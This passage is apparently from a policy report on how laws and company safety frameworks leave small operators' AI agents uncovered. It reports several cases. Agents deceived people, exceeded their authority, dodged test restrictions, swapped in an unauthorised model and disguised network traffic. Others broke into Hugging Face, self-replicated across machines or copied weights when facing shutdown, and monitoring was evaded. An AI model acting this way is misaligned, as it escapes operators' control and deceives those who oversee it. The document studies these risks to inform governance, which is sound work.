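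*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine in 2025. The agent sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to employees who asked for them and lost money over the month. Months later Anthropic tried again with better models and a more elaborate scaffold, which included a second agent acting as chief executive. This worked much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. The models are now old, so the example is weak evidence of how well a 2026 agent would do, but it shows that a gain in one setting may not carry over to another where people actively exploit the agent.

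Even a perfect score on these tests would show that an agent has a capability, but not how likely the agent is to use it. A low score may understate a model's capability because the evaluators used a poor scaffold. GPT-5.6 Sol appeared almost three times as capable in OpenAI's scaffold as in the official one.

### Why rules for models miss scaffolds

Land's scaffold added nothing to the training compute of any model. Under the EU's one-third rule, such software can never make its author a model provider, however much it improves the results. The American frontier laws also depend on compute, so someone who only writes a scaffold isn't a frontier developer under any of them.

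Volunteers also maintain scaffolds and publish the code for anyone to copy. Revenue thresholds exempt them, and a duty to hire auditors would probably end their projects while existing copies stayed in use. When a scaffold combines several companies' models, responsibility is even harder to assign. Land built his final system with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3. Each company can assess its own model, but neither has a duty to assess the two together.

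### Agents as AI systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act can reach scaffolds in a way that the American frontier laws can't, because it regulates AI systems as well as models. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that agents are not a separate legal category because the existing definitions already cover them. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model, and its interface helps make the whole an AI system. A scaffold published without a model is harder to classify. It can't infer anything until a user connects a model, so it may be only a component.

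Most of the duties on AI systems depend on how people use them. Article 5 prohibits some uses, such as harmful manipulation. Under Article 50, which has applied since August 2026, people must be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI system. The European Commission (2026) named agents alongside chatbots in its guidelines on this requirement. Neither article requires a way to stop an agent.

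Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design AI systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them, with a stop button or something similar, but it applies only to high-risk systems. Legislators have postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. A system is high-risk if it serves as a safety component in certain regulated products or if its intended use falls in one of eight areas, which include education and the administration of justice. The example company's ordering agent fits neither description. The same software would probably be high-risk if a college used it to choose between applicants.

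Article 2(12) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are marketed or put into service as high-risk systems or fall under Article 5 or 50. A recital adds that components that are sold or otherwise monetised do not qualify for open-source treatment. An unpaid developer who releases an ordering agent under such a licence would therefore usually have no duty under the Act to make sure it can be stopped.

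Draft guidelines from May 2026 could narrow this exemption. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the Commission proposes to treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials, and that a bare disclaimer would not be enough if such uses were still foreseeable. If the final text keeps this approach, an open-source agent whose documentation invites people to use it for anything might count as high-risk and lose the exemption. The Commission's page on agents doesn't discuss the exemption and describes the Commission's thinking on agents as preliminary. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists further guidelines, including ones on responsibilities along the chain of suppliers and on substantial modifications.

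Supervision is also divided between national authorities, which oversee AI systems, and the Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models. The AI Office oversees a system only if the same company made both the system and its model, so two regulators are responsible for an agent that combines a volunteer's scaffold with another developer's model.

### Testing models inside scaffolds

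Developers can reply that they already allow for scaffolds. Under the Code of Practice, providers of models with systemic risk must test those models with tools and scaffolding, look for the limits of what the models can do, and leave a safety margin for later improvements in capability. Gardhouse and colleagues counted 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta had refused to sign.

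The programming results support this reply. If most good scaffolds perform within a few points of each other, a developer that tests its model in one of them learns most of what the model could do in the others. Rules for scaffold authors would then address little risk that the developer's assessment of the model had missed.

This holds less well when somebody writes a new kind of scaffold after the release. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that model providers can't fully anticipate risks that appear only once a model is placed in a particular design, with particular tools and surroundings. Sol's low score initially puzzled even the staff of OpenAI, which had built the model. Land finished his system in December 2025, soon after the models in it came out, and developers wouldn't normally test their models in combination with a rival's.

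A later discovery is less serious for a closed model because its developer still controls every copy. The developer of an open-weight model has to rely on the safety margin it chose before release, and the evidence gives little guidance on how large that margin should be. A margin based on the programming results would be a few points, but the two ARC-AGI-3 scaffolds differ by 37 points.

### Controls at the time of use

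Since a model's capability now depends partly on how people run it, some researchers want governments to regulate that directly. In the preprint *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assesses twenty possible controls and judges that large providers already have the commercial groundwork for fifteen. He means that the technology is in use, not that it forms a complete and reliable system of oversight. The ratings are one author's judgement, and a second rater who checked seven agreed on five.

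Ansari rated the controls for commercial providers and noted that many lose their effectiveness when operators run models on their own machines. The last column of the table shows how this limitation applies to five of the controls.

| Control | How it works | Model on a provider's servers | Operator's own copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account identity and request logs | Link each request to a customer | In use | No outside party receives the requests |
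| Rate limits | Cap how much each customer can run | In use | Only the operator's hardware sets a limit |
| Action permissions | Check each tool request against written rules | In use | Works if the operator installs it |
| Sandboxing | Confines tools to an isolated environment | In use, though many customers must build their own | Works if the operator builds it |
| Off-switch | Suspends a customer or withdraws a model | In use | The operator must stop its own machines |

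Other proposals would let an outsider confirm which model produced an answer, and so could expose an undisclosed modified copy. Ansari expects secure hardware to make this practical within two or three years. Cryptographic proofs could do the same without special hardware, but they are still far too slow for large models, and he expects them to become practical in five to ten years.

He also rates each of the twenty controls against people who try to defeat it. Thirteen are adequate against a user with few resources, and none is adequate against a state that runs its own servers. Controls outside the model, such as a separate program that checks permissions, can still work after fine-tuning removes the model's refusals, unless the person who did the fine-tuning also controls that program, as the example company does.

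These ratings describe misuse better than loss of control. A company that could lose control of its agent wants its controls to work, so it has every reason to install permission checks and a sandbox, and it can do so with a downloaded model. No frontier rule requires it to, though, and a ten-person company may not know how. But Ansari's list of possible adversaries includes developers, deployers, users and people who modify models or build scaffolds, and not the agent itself. If the permission checks run on a machine the agent can reach through its command line, the agent might be able to change them, and his ratings don't estimate how likely that is. An operator would do better to keep the checks and the off-switch on a separate machine, under credentials the agent never holds.

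Privacy is the other main constraint. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to communications surveillance, and it is unclear whether European data protection law would permit monitoring detailed enough for enforcement. Operators can avoid most of the privacy problem by checking their own agents, because no outsider has to read the requests. Providers also filter outputs in different ways, so a law requiring filtering would have to define what counts.

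## Company safety frameworks beyond the company's own servers

The companies with the most capable models have their own rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. They publish these rules in frontier safety frameworks, which describe the capabilities that worry them, how they will test for them, and which safeguards they will add if tests find those capabilities. Anthropic released its first framework in September 2023. Frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California now requires large frontier developers to publish one, and New York will from January 2027. Many of the safeguards work only while the developer runs the model itself.

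### How a framework works

A developer first sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls them Critical Capability Levels. The developer then tests each new model. If the model has reached a threshold, or the tests can't rule that out, the developer strengthens its safeguards and decides whether to deploy the model and to whom. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, divides the safeguards into security measures that stop outsiders from obtaining the model's weights and mitigations that limit what users can do.

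OpenAI followed these steps with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, the company announced that it could not rule out that the model had "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level OpenAI uses. In September it confirmed that rating and began releasing the model, but limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI could restrict access this way because Astra runs on servers the company controls.

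Thresholds leave a lot to judgement. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and experts disagreed over whether this met the Critical threshold. Fortune (2026) reported that the threshold requires a model to find previously unknown software flaws "of all severity levels", and that it was unclear whether the flaws in this attack qualified. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave every company less than 25% for defining how much risk it would accept.

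### Loss of control in four frameworks

| Company | Latest version | Treatment of loss of control | Approach to use outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Risk Reports covering all deployed models | Vets and monitors customers; does not publish Claude's weights |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Studies related abilities, without thresholds that trigger safeguards | Tested a hostile fine-tune of an open-weight model before release |
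| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | Combined with risks from automated AI research | Considers agency and tool use when assessing a model |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, April 2026 | A section of its own | Applies the same standards to open and closed releases |

Anthropic used to link loss of control to a threshold for automating AI research. Once a model crossed it, the company had to identify the risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that this was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence and required more subjective judgement than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway.

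Two weeks later, version 3.0 rewrote the policy around Risk Reports and a public roadmap of safety goals. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy had committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company dropped that promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. Version 3.2 gave Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to approve outside reviewers of the Risk Reports.

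OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds and required safeguards for three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Abilities closer to loss of control, such as a model copying itself or undermining safeguards, are in its "Research Categories". According to The Decoder, OpenAI understands these abilities less well and develops threat models and tests for them. This division may change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was revising its rules.

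Google DeepMind covered misalignment separately in version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025. It suggested, as a first safeguard, an automated monitor that checks a model's written reasoning for signs that the model is working against human control. Version 3.1 combined misalignment with risks from automated AI research. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in the Frontier Risk newsletter, judged the update an improvement but criticised its continued reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability. Meta added loss of control to its framework in 2026, when it began testing how models behave with more autonomy and whether the controls on them work.

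*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found in December 2025 that safeguards against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped" and companies mostly described open research questions. All the companies in the table except OpenAI have since revised their frameworks, so that judgement may be out of date. But a safeguard that a developer has only begun to research is unlikely to be ready for a small company that downloads a model.

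### Safeguards that end when the weights leave

In October 2024 Anthropic described four layers of protection that it planned for its more dangerous models:

1. Access controls decide which customers can use the model with fewer restrictions.
2. Classifiers, which are smaller models, screen requests and answers as they pass through.
3. Slower monitoring software examines suspicious conversations in more depth afterwards.
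4. Staff respond to newly discovered ways around the safeguards by retraining the classifiers or changing the model's instructions.

Anthropic designed these layers mainly to stop people from misusing the model to make weapons. Like account bans and withdrawing a model from service, they work only if Anthropic runs the model or controls access to it. Someone with their own copy of the weights would bypass them all. This is one reason developers spend so much to prevent theft of their weights. A developer that publishes its weights gives up the same safeguards.

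The Chinese developer Z.ai wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, to address this problem. It is adapted from an earlier framework whose safeguards for medium-risk models were identity checks on users, restrictions on the model's inputs and outputs, and oversight of where customers deploy it. Open release removes all of these, and according to the new framework, safety training is the only safeguard in the model and its software that still applies once the weights are public. Further training can undo it.

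Some regard filtering dangerous material out of the training data as one of the most durable defences, because a user can't reactivate what the model never learned. Filtering works better against biological weapons than against loss of control. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses, but an agent that escaped its operator would mostly use ordinary abilities, such as writing code and registering accounts, that customers want it to have.

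Operators can replace some of the lost safeguards themselves. For example, they can run a guard model, which checks requests and responses, if the developer publishes one alongside the main model. Tse and colleagues note that anyone can disable a guard model, but that it still helps prevent accidents and gives downstream developers something to build on. The example company would want to keep it running, but the guard model would need to look for attempts to avoid shutdown as well as harmful requests, and someone on staff would need to know how to respond to a warning.

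Customers can also fine-tune some closed models through the developer's service. Tse and colleagues point out that this can override a model's safeguards too, but the developer can still monitor the modified version and withdraw it.

#### What developers do before publishing weights

OpenAI ran worst-case fine-tuning tests on gpt-oss-120b, applying its safety thresholds to weights it planned to publish. Such tests suit a model that strangers will modify, but these covered biology and cybersecurity, so they provided little evidence about whether a modified copy would resist its operator.

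Meta says its standards cover open releases, models behind a controlled interface, and closed models. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* found the remaining risks, including loss of control, acceptable, but only for deployment within Meta AI, the company's own service. Such a finding doesn't carry over to published weights, because it depends on protections around the service. Muse Glimmer, which Meta published as an open-weight model in August, would therefore need a separate assessment. According to Tse and colleagues, Meta acknowledges in its framework that methods for monitoring open-weight models after release are underdeveloped.

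### Which open-weight developers have a framework

METR listed twelve companies with frontier safety policies around the end of 2025. Some of them, including Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, publish open weights. The list did not include Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Xiaomi or Mistral. These companies may still have had internal processes, and any of them could have published a policy since.

Z.ai's position has changed, because it co-wrote the November 2026 framework. But the framework only makes recommendations to developers in general, and doesn't commit Z.ai to following them. It recommends setting lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, and testing what a well-resourced outsider could get from the weights by fine-tuning them. Developers can then publish models in the green zone, but should restrict or stage the release of those in the yellow zone and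 hold back those in the red zone. If a published model turns out to be red, the developer has to rely on hosts and other companies to respond.

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. They intend to add it if such evidence appears. They still adopt the "red lines" of the earlier framework, which include loss of control, so a model that crossed that line would be held back. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-wrote the earlier framework, has also tested whether models can copy themselves with limited resources, as it reports in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026).

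The lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring, because developers would rarely hear about an operator losing control of a downloaded model. The accident risks that Tse and colleagues do list, such as accidental damage to safeguards and flaws that spread from one model to many applications, could also contribute to such a loss of control.

In August 2026 Z.ai also held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Selected security companies tested it during that time. Z.ai then published the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, under the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify and redistribute them. The delay gave defenders some warning and Z.ai a chance to change its mind, but Z.ai had no control over the model once the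 weights were public.

Reflection, an American start-up, rated its first open-weight model "Limited" for loss of control and three other risks under its Open Safety Framework (Reflection Team, *Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). The rating means that the model doesn't materially expand the threats compared with similar open-weight models. Because the standard is relative, these models as a group can become more dangerous without any of them losing a Limited rating. Tse and colleagues similarly warn that small increases in risk add up over successive releases.

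Whether the EU would require Reflection to assess these risks depends on how much compute it used to train Beam. Pre-training the model, which has 23.4 billion active parameters, on 23.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold of 10^25. Reflection then ran 10,500 chips for four weeks of reinforcement learning. If each chip sustained 2.7 × 10^14 operations a second, less than the peak speed of the much older A100, the total would exceed the threshold. The EU would then presume that the model poses systemic risk if Reflection put it on the European market.

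#### Tests of GLM-5.2

In 2026, SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risk management, tested Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks and on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relied on TechCrunch's reporting. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that it couldn't finish the cyber test. SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on these tasks.

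Government testers found a similar capability gap. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro behind closed models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, rated GLM-5.2 about equal overall to GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier.

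CAISI described GLM-5.2's safeguards as mixed. The model helped develop cyberattacks, and it blocked some sensitive biology questions but fewer than American models did.

These results mainly concern misuse, but one of CAISI's findings is more relevant to loss of control. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist agent hijacking through prompt injection better than other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested.

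### The EU Code of Practice

The Code of Practice turns a company's framework into a commitment to the European Commission. Signatories with a systemic-risk model must write a framework, follow it and keep it up to date. They must always assess the risks of loss of control, harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to explain how its practices fit the Code and California's law.

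The Code addresses use by others in two main ways. A signatory's safeguards must withstand attacks such as hostile fine-tuning, given how the company releases the model. This standard is demanding for open-weight models, because current safeguards usually fail against such modifications, according to Tse and colleagues. Signatories must also monitor their models after release, which can include watching software repositories and public forums for patterns of use. A developer might learn from a forum that people were removing its model's safeguards, but it would probably not learn about an agent that had escaped from a ten-person company.

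OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. None of the large Chinese developers was on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025, but the AI Act still applies to any covered model they offer in the EU. The Code places no duties on a deployer that only downloads and runs a model.

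### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

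An auditor could question a signatory's decision to publish weights, which is relevant to Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. But a company's internal controls and board committees don't apply to copies that other people have downloaded. The six open-weight developers missing from METR's list didn't sign the accord either. According to the personal newsletter LobsterBlog, an earlier voluntary White House scheme for reviewing models' cyber abilities before release explicitly exempted open-weight models.

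## How much loss-of-control risk lies outside the covered developers

Neither the frontier laws nor the company frameworks require a small operator to keep control of its agent. How much that matters depends on how likely such an agent is to escape and how much harm it could then do. To escape, an agent would have to keep running unsupervised, obtain money or computing power, copy itself to another machine and resist removal. Researchers have tested copying most directly. They know much less about whether an agent would attempt any of these steps without being told to.

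### Running unwatched

An agent needs no special ability to run unwatched, because its operator can start it and leave. What the agent will do while unwatched is uncertain. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises an assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. On hard tasks, these agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the task or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. An agent that exceeds its limits is therefore more likely to be pursuing its assigned task than seeking independence.

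Agents behave this way outside the big laboratories too. *Evaluating Frontier-Model Agent Skills with Open-Weight Models in a Science Gateway* (2026) describes tests on a working science gateway, an online platform through which scientists run software on shared computers. While doing their assigned tasks, the agents got round a restriction that was part of the experiment, though they were not explicitly trying to raise their scores. An effect that had looked statistically significant disappeared once the researchers enforced the restriction from a part of the system that the agents had no permission to change. A small firm could protect itself in the same way, but someone there would have to think of doing so.

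### Getting money and computing power

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a benchmark called RepliBench to test the skills an AI would need to spread across the internet. Its tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. According to AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at getting money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves on a new machine and keeping access to it.

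AISI cautions that the tasks are simplified versions of real ones, and that an escaping model would have to complete several in a row without being detected. A model with an independent 60% chance of passing each of four stages would complete all four about 13% of the time. Repeated attempts would improve those odds, but each failure would leave traces. AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, though that judgement is now a year old. The UK government said that the report measured performance in controlled tests, not real-world risk.

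A small operator can make this step much easier by giving its agent money. The example company's agent has a payment account, so it doesn't need to earn money or open an account under a false name.

An agent might also start a rogue deployment, METR's term for agents running without human knowledge or permission, simply to finish its task. The podcast host Robert Wiblin describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a particular older model through an account that had run out of credit. Claude noted that the scoring program checked only the output, searched online for someone offering a free AI model, and used that instead. Wiblin argues that resource limits like this are the main reason a model in mid-2026 might start a rogue deployment. More computing power makes an agent more likely to finish its task. Firms with tight budgets have good reason to set such limits.

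### Copying itself

The most direct evidence on open-weight models comes from *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, by Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities. They placed an agent on one simulated machine and a deliberately vulnerable web application on another, and told the agent to break in and install a working copy of a model and its scaffold. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests. Because customers can't download the weights of closed models, those models copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B instead.

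| Model | Weights | Runs | Refused | Working copy, all runs | Working copy, runs without a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Open | 26 | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Open | 124 | 62% | 7% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Open | 31 | 0% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 59 | 19% | 27% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Closed | 36 | 0% | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Closed | 82 | 56% | 15% | 33% |
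| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 40 | 10% | 72% | 81% |

The last column better measures what the models can do. The refusals matter mostly for misuse, because they show how often a model declined a person's order to break in. They were also inconsistent, and the researchers could avoid them by presenting the task as a security exercise.

Copies could make further copies. In one trial, the researchers gave a single prompt to Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada. It installed itself on a machine in the United States, that copy did the same in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same in India. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers stopped it. In a larger set of runs with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate excluding refusals fell from 19% for the first copy to 9% for the second and 6% for the third.

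Whether a population of copies would grow depends on a simple product:

growth per generation = p × n

Let p be the chance that one attempt produces a working copy, and n the number of attempts each copy makes before someone shuts it down. The population grows if p × n is above 1. Each copy would need about 12 attempts at a success rate of 9%, and about 17 at 6%. Air and colleagues report that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite an industry estimate that companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. If vulnerable machines were plentiful, an agent would have ample time to make that many attempts.

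An AI agent can copy itself only to a machine with a powerful enough graphics processor (GPU) and enough storage, and few servers on the internet qualify. Air and colleagues think finding suitable targets is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory, but they did not test this. In their tests, each target machine had one easy flaw and none of the defences a business would normally run, and the prompt gave the agent the target's address. Replication depends heavily on the setup. In earlier work by Pan and colleagues, a much older open-weight model copied itself in 70% of trials when it already had access to the second machine.

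An agent built on a hosted model has less to copy than one built on an open-weight model. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), a study of replication risk, open-weight agents had to copy all of the model's weights and the application code, whereas agents using closed models copied only their software and settings, because the model stayed on its provider's servers. Copies that rely on a hosted model start quickly, but the provider can stop them all by closing the account.

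### Whether an agent would try

Air and colleagues told their agents to replicate, so their results concern capability. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* tested propensity by putting agents under pressure. In one scenario, the agent's deployment was due for deletion, and the number of running copies fell over time. The agent had access to a cluster, a group of machines that run programs together, and the researchers recorded whether it created a new copy of itself. Air and colleagues report that more than half of the models in that study attempted to replicate under such operational pressures. The scenario resembles the example company's scheduled shutdown, although an agent in a test has easy access to the means of copying itself.

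Unusual training can also produce the behaviour. In an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues that the Palisade researchers cite, Claude 3 Opus copied its own weights out in 35% to 80% of trials after fine-tuning on documents saying it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% without that training. At the end of 2025, however, AISI had no evidence of models attempting to replicate spontaneously, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The attempts so far have depended on situations that researchers designed to provoke them, but some of those situations, such as a looming shutdown or a shortage of computing power, also arise in ordinary businesses.

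### Resisting removal

In a 2024 analysis, METR called this threat "rogue replication", in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. According to PulseAugur's automated summary, *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR thought authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden clusters of such agents. METR still gave low priority to a separate test threshold for rogue replication. It preferred to test general autonomy and the ability to adapt, which the threat would depend on anyway.

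In its 2026 assessment, METR concluded that agents inside the four big developers could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. The agents were weak at stealth and at anticipating an opponent's actions. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

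The big developers have security staff who can run such an investigation, and a ten-person company doesn't. Even the big developers' monitoring is imperfect. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic, acting in place of an AI model, and disabled or fooled its monitoring software with modest effort. The researcher's own notes would have revealed the plan almost immediately if Anthropic had been monitoring them too, so METR thinks that today's models, which do their hard reasoning in writing, would find this very difficult. That protection depends on someone reading the reasoning, and a small operator can record its agent's reasoning just as easily but may never look at it.

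Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual GPU use and network scanning as signs of a self-copying agent. But companies that work with AI models also move large files and start model servers every day, so these signs are easy to miss.

### The incidents of 2026

Public accounts of agents exceeding their limits this year mostly concern models from the largest developers, and most describe tests. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, by the law professor Kate Klonick (2026), describes how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Saunders gives a dated timeline in *AIPolitics 25*. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, covers two other cases in *Incident 1633* and on its page for AI evaluation organizations.

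| When | Who ran the agent | Model | What happened | Outcome | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–13 July | OpenAI, in an internal cyber test | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model | Left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July; OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its models were responsible | Klonick; Saunders |
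| Disclosed 30 July | Anthropic and the security firm Irregular, in a cyber test | Claude Opus 4.7 | Reached a real company whose domain name matched that of a fictional target | The database describes the company's live systems as compromised | AI Incident Database |
| From 26 July | AISI, in cyber tests | Mythos 5 (Anthropic) and GPT-5.6 Sol | Took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Mythos 5 | AISI contained the activity; no real-world harm identified | AI Incident Database |
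| 2026 | An evaluator | Claude Opus 4.6 | Replaced a model it had no credit to use with a free one found online | Limited to the test | Wiblin |
| 2026 | Programming benchmark | Gemini (Google) | Disguised a network request as traffic to the model's own server | A stricter set-up blocked it | SWE-Bench Pro V2 |
| Published November | A science gateway | Agents under test | Got round an experimental restriction | The researchers moved the restriction out of the agents' reach | *Evaluating Frontier-Model Agent Skills* |

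The developer did not always operate the agents. AISI's agents ran on covered developers' models, but AISI chose the set-up. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the institute deliberately enabled internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, some prompts contained errors, and nobody had built live monitoring for the tests. The agents did not break out of a sandbox, but in some runs they exceeded their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended. Many of Mythos 5's actions reportedly involved deceptive attempts to make real software developers accept malicious code. Since a specialist government institute set up its agents this way, a small firm could too.

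### Agents run by small organisations

Verified cases from individuals and small firms are harder to find, and most are less serious. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) used open-source intelligence (publicly available information) to look for such cases, focusing on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend. They argue that laboratory tests can show behaviour that would never occur in ordinary use, so researchers also need evidence from the real world.

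Intelligibberish's *698 Times AI Lied, Cheated, and Schemed* (2026), a second-hand account of the original report, describes agents that gave themselves wider permissions or changed live databases without approval. One agent took over another agent's account after losing its own access. The damage included the deletion of two and a half years of students' submitted work and roughly $270,000 in losses from a cryptocurrency treasury. These incidents are what Stix and colleagues call deviations, which are harmful but fairly easy to contain. None involved an agent establishing itself on a new machine where its operator could not reach it.

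A case at METR shows how easily a small organisation can leave an agent exposed. METR disclosed in August that one of its researchers had run agents on a personal cloud server, deliberately reachable from the internet behind a Google login. An AI had written the dashboard that controlled the agents, and a fault in it silently switched off the login check. Outsiders stole a key to METR's account for publicly available models but, as far as METR knows, did not reach its most sensitive data. This was a theft, not an escape, but most small operators know far less about securing agents than METR, which studies rogue agents.

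#### What the silence is worth

The public record overstates the large developers' share of incidents because those developers are easier to observe. They keep logs, outside evaluators test their models, and journalists follow them closely. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* relies mainly on public reporting, plus two cases that companies shared anonymously, and METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies kept to themselves or failed to catch. Small operators are even less visible, and few have any duty to report.

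Suppose nobody had reported an escape from a small operator. If each escape had a chance q of becoming public, N escapes would all stay hidden with probability (1 − q)^N. If half of all escapes became public, more than four or five would be unlikely to all stay hidden. If only one in a hundred did, there would still be a 5% chance of hearing about none of nearly 300 escapes. The lack of reports is much stronger evidence against large disasters, since victims and police would notice those whatever the operator did.

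### Escapes as poor engineering

Sceptics read this year's incidents as ordinary security failures. Klonick argues that OpenAI disabled its own safeguards, misconfigured its test environment and then described the result as proof of its models' power. She quotes the security specialist Dan Guido, who called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Two long-standing critics of environmental alarmism pointed out in Breakthrough Journal in November that every high-profile incident involved models in settings designed to test their limits. OpenAI's agents had impossible tasks, a virtually unlimited computing budget and a poorly secured sandbox. They see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards.

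SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise recommends established security practices, such as isolating any machine that runs code and giving programs short-lived credentials with few permissions. It describes only the intruder's speed and autonomy as new.

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner disagreed in Fortune, arguing that specialists had long expected such a breach and that the best of them still don't know how to prevent one. Both sides can be partly right. Better isolation would probably have stopped the July breakout, but isolation limits what an agent can do without stopping it from trying.

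If the sceptics are right that escapes come from careless set-ups, escapes should be more common among small operators with less expertise. Some of the conditions at OpenAI, particularly its enormous computing budget, are rare elsewhere, but missing safeguards are not. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, notes that Hugging Face already offers thousands of versions of open-weight models from which someone has deliberately removed every guardrail.

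Klonick argues that most existing and proposed rules do not cover laboratories' internal use of models, which is where the July breakout happened. The FRONTIER Act would partly change that by making large developers report on their internal use. Her point is still a fair warning that rules aimed at small operators could distract from weaknesses in the rules for large ones.

### Why the gap may be minor

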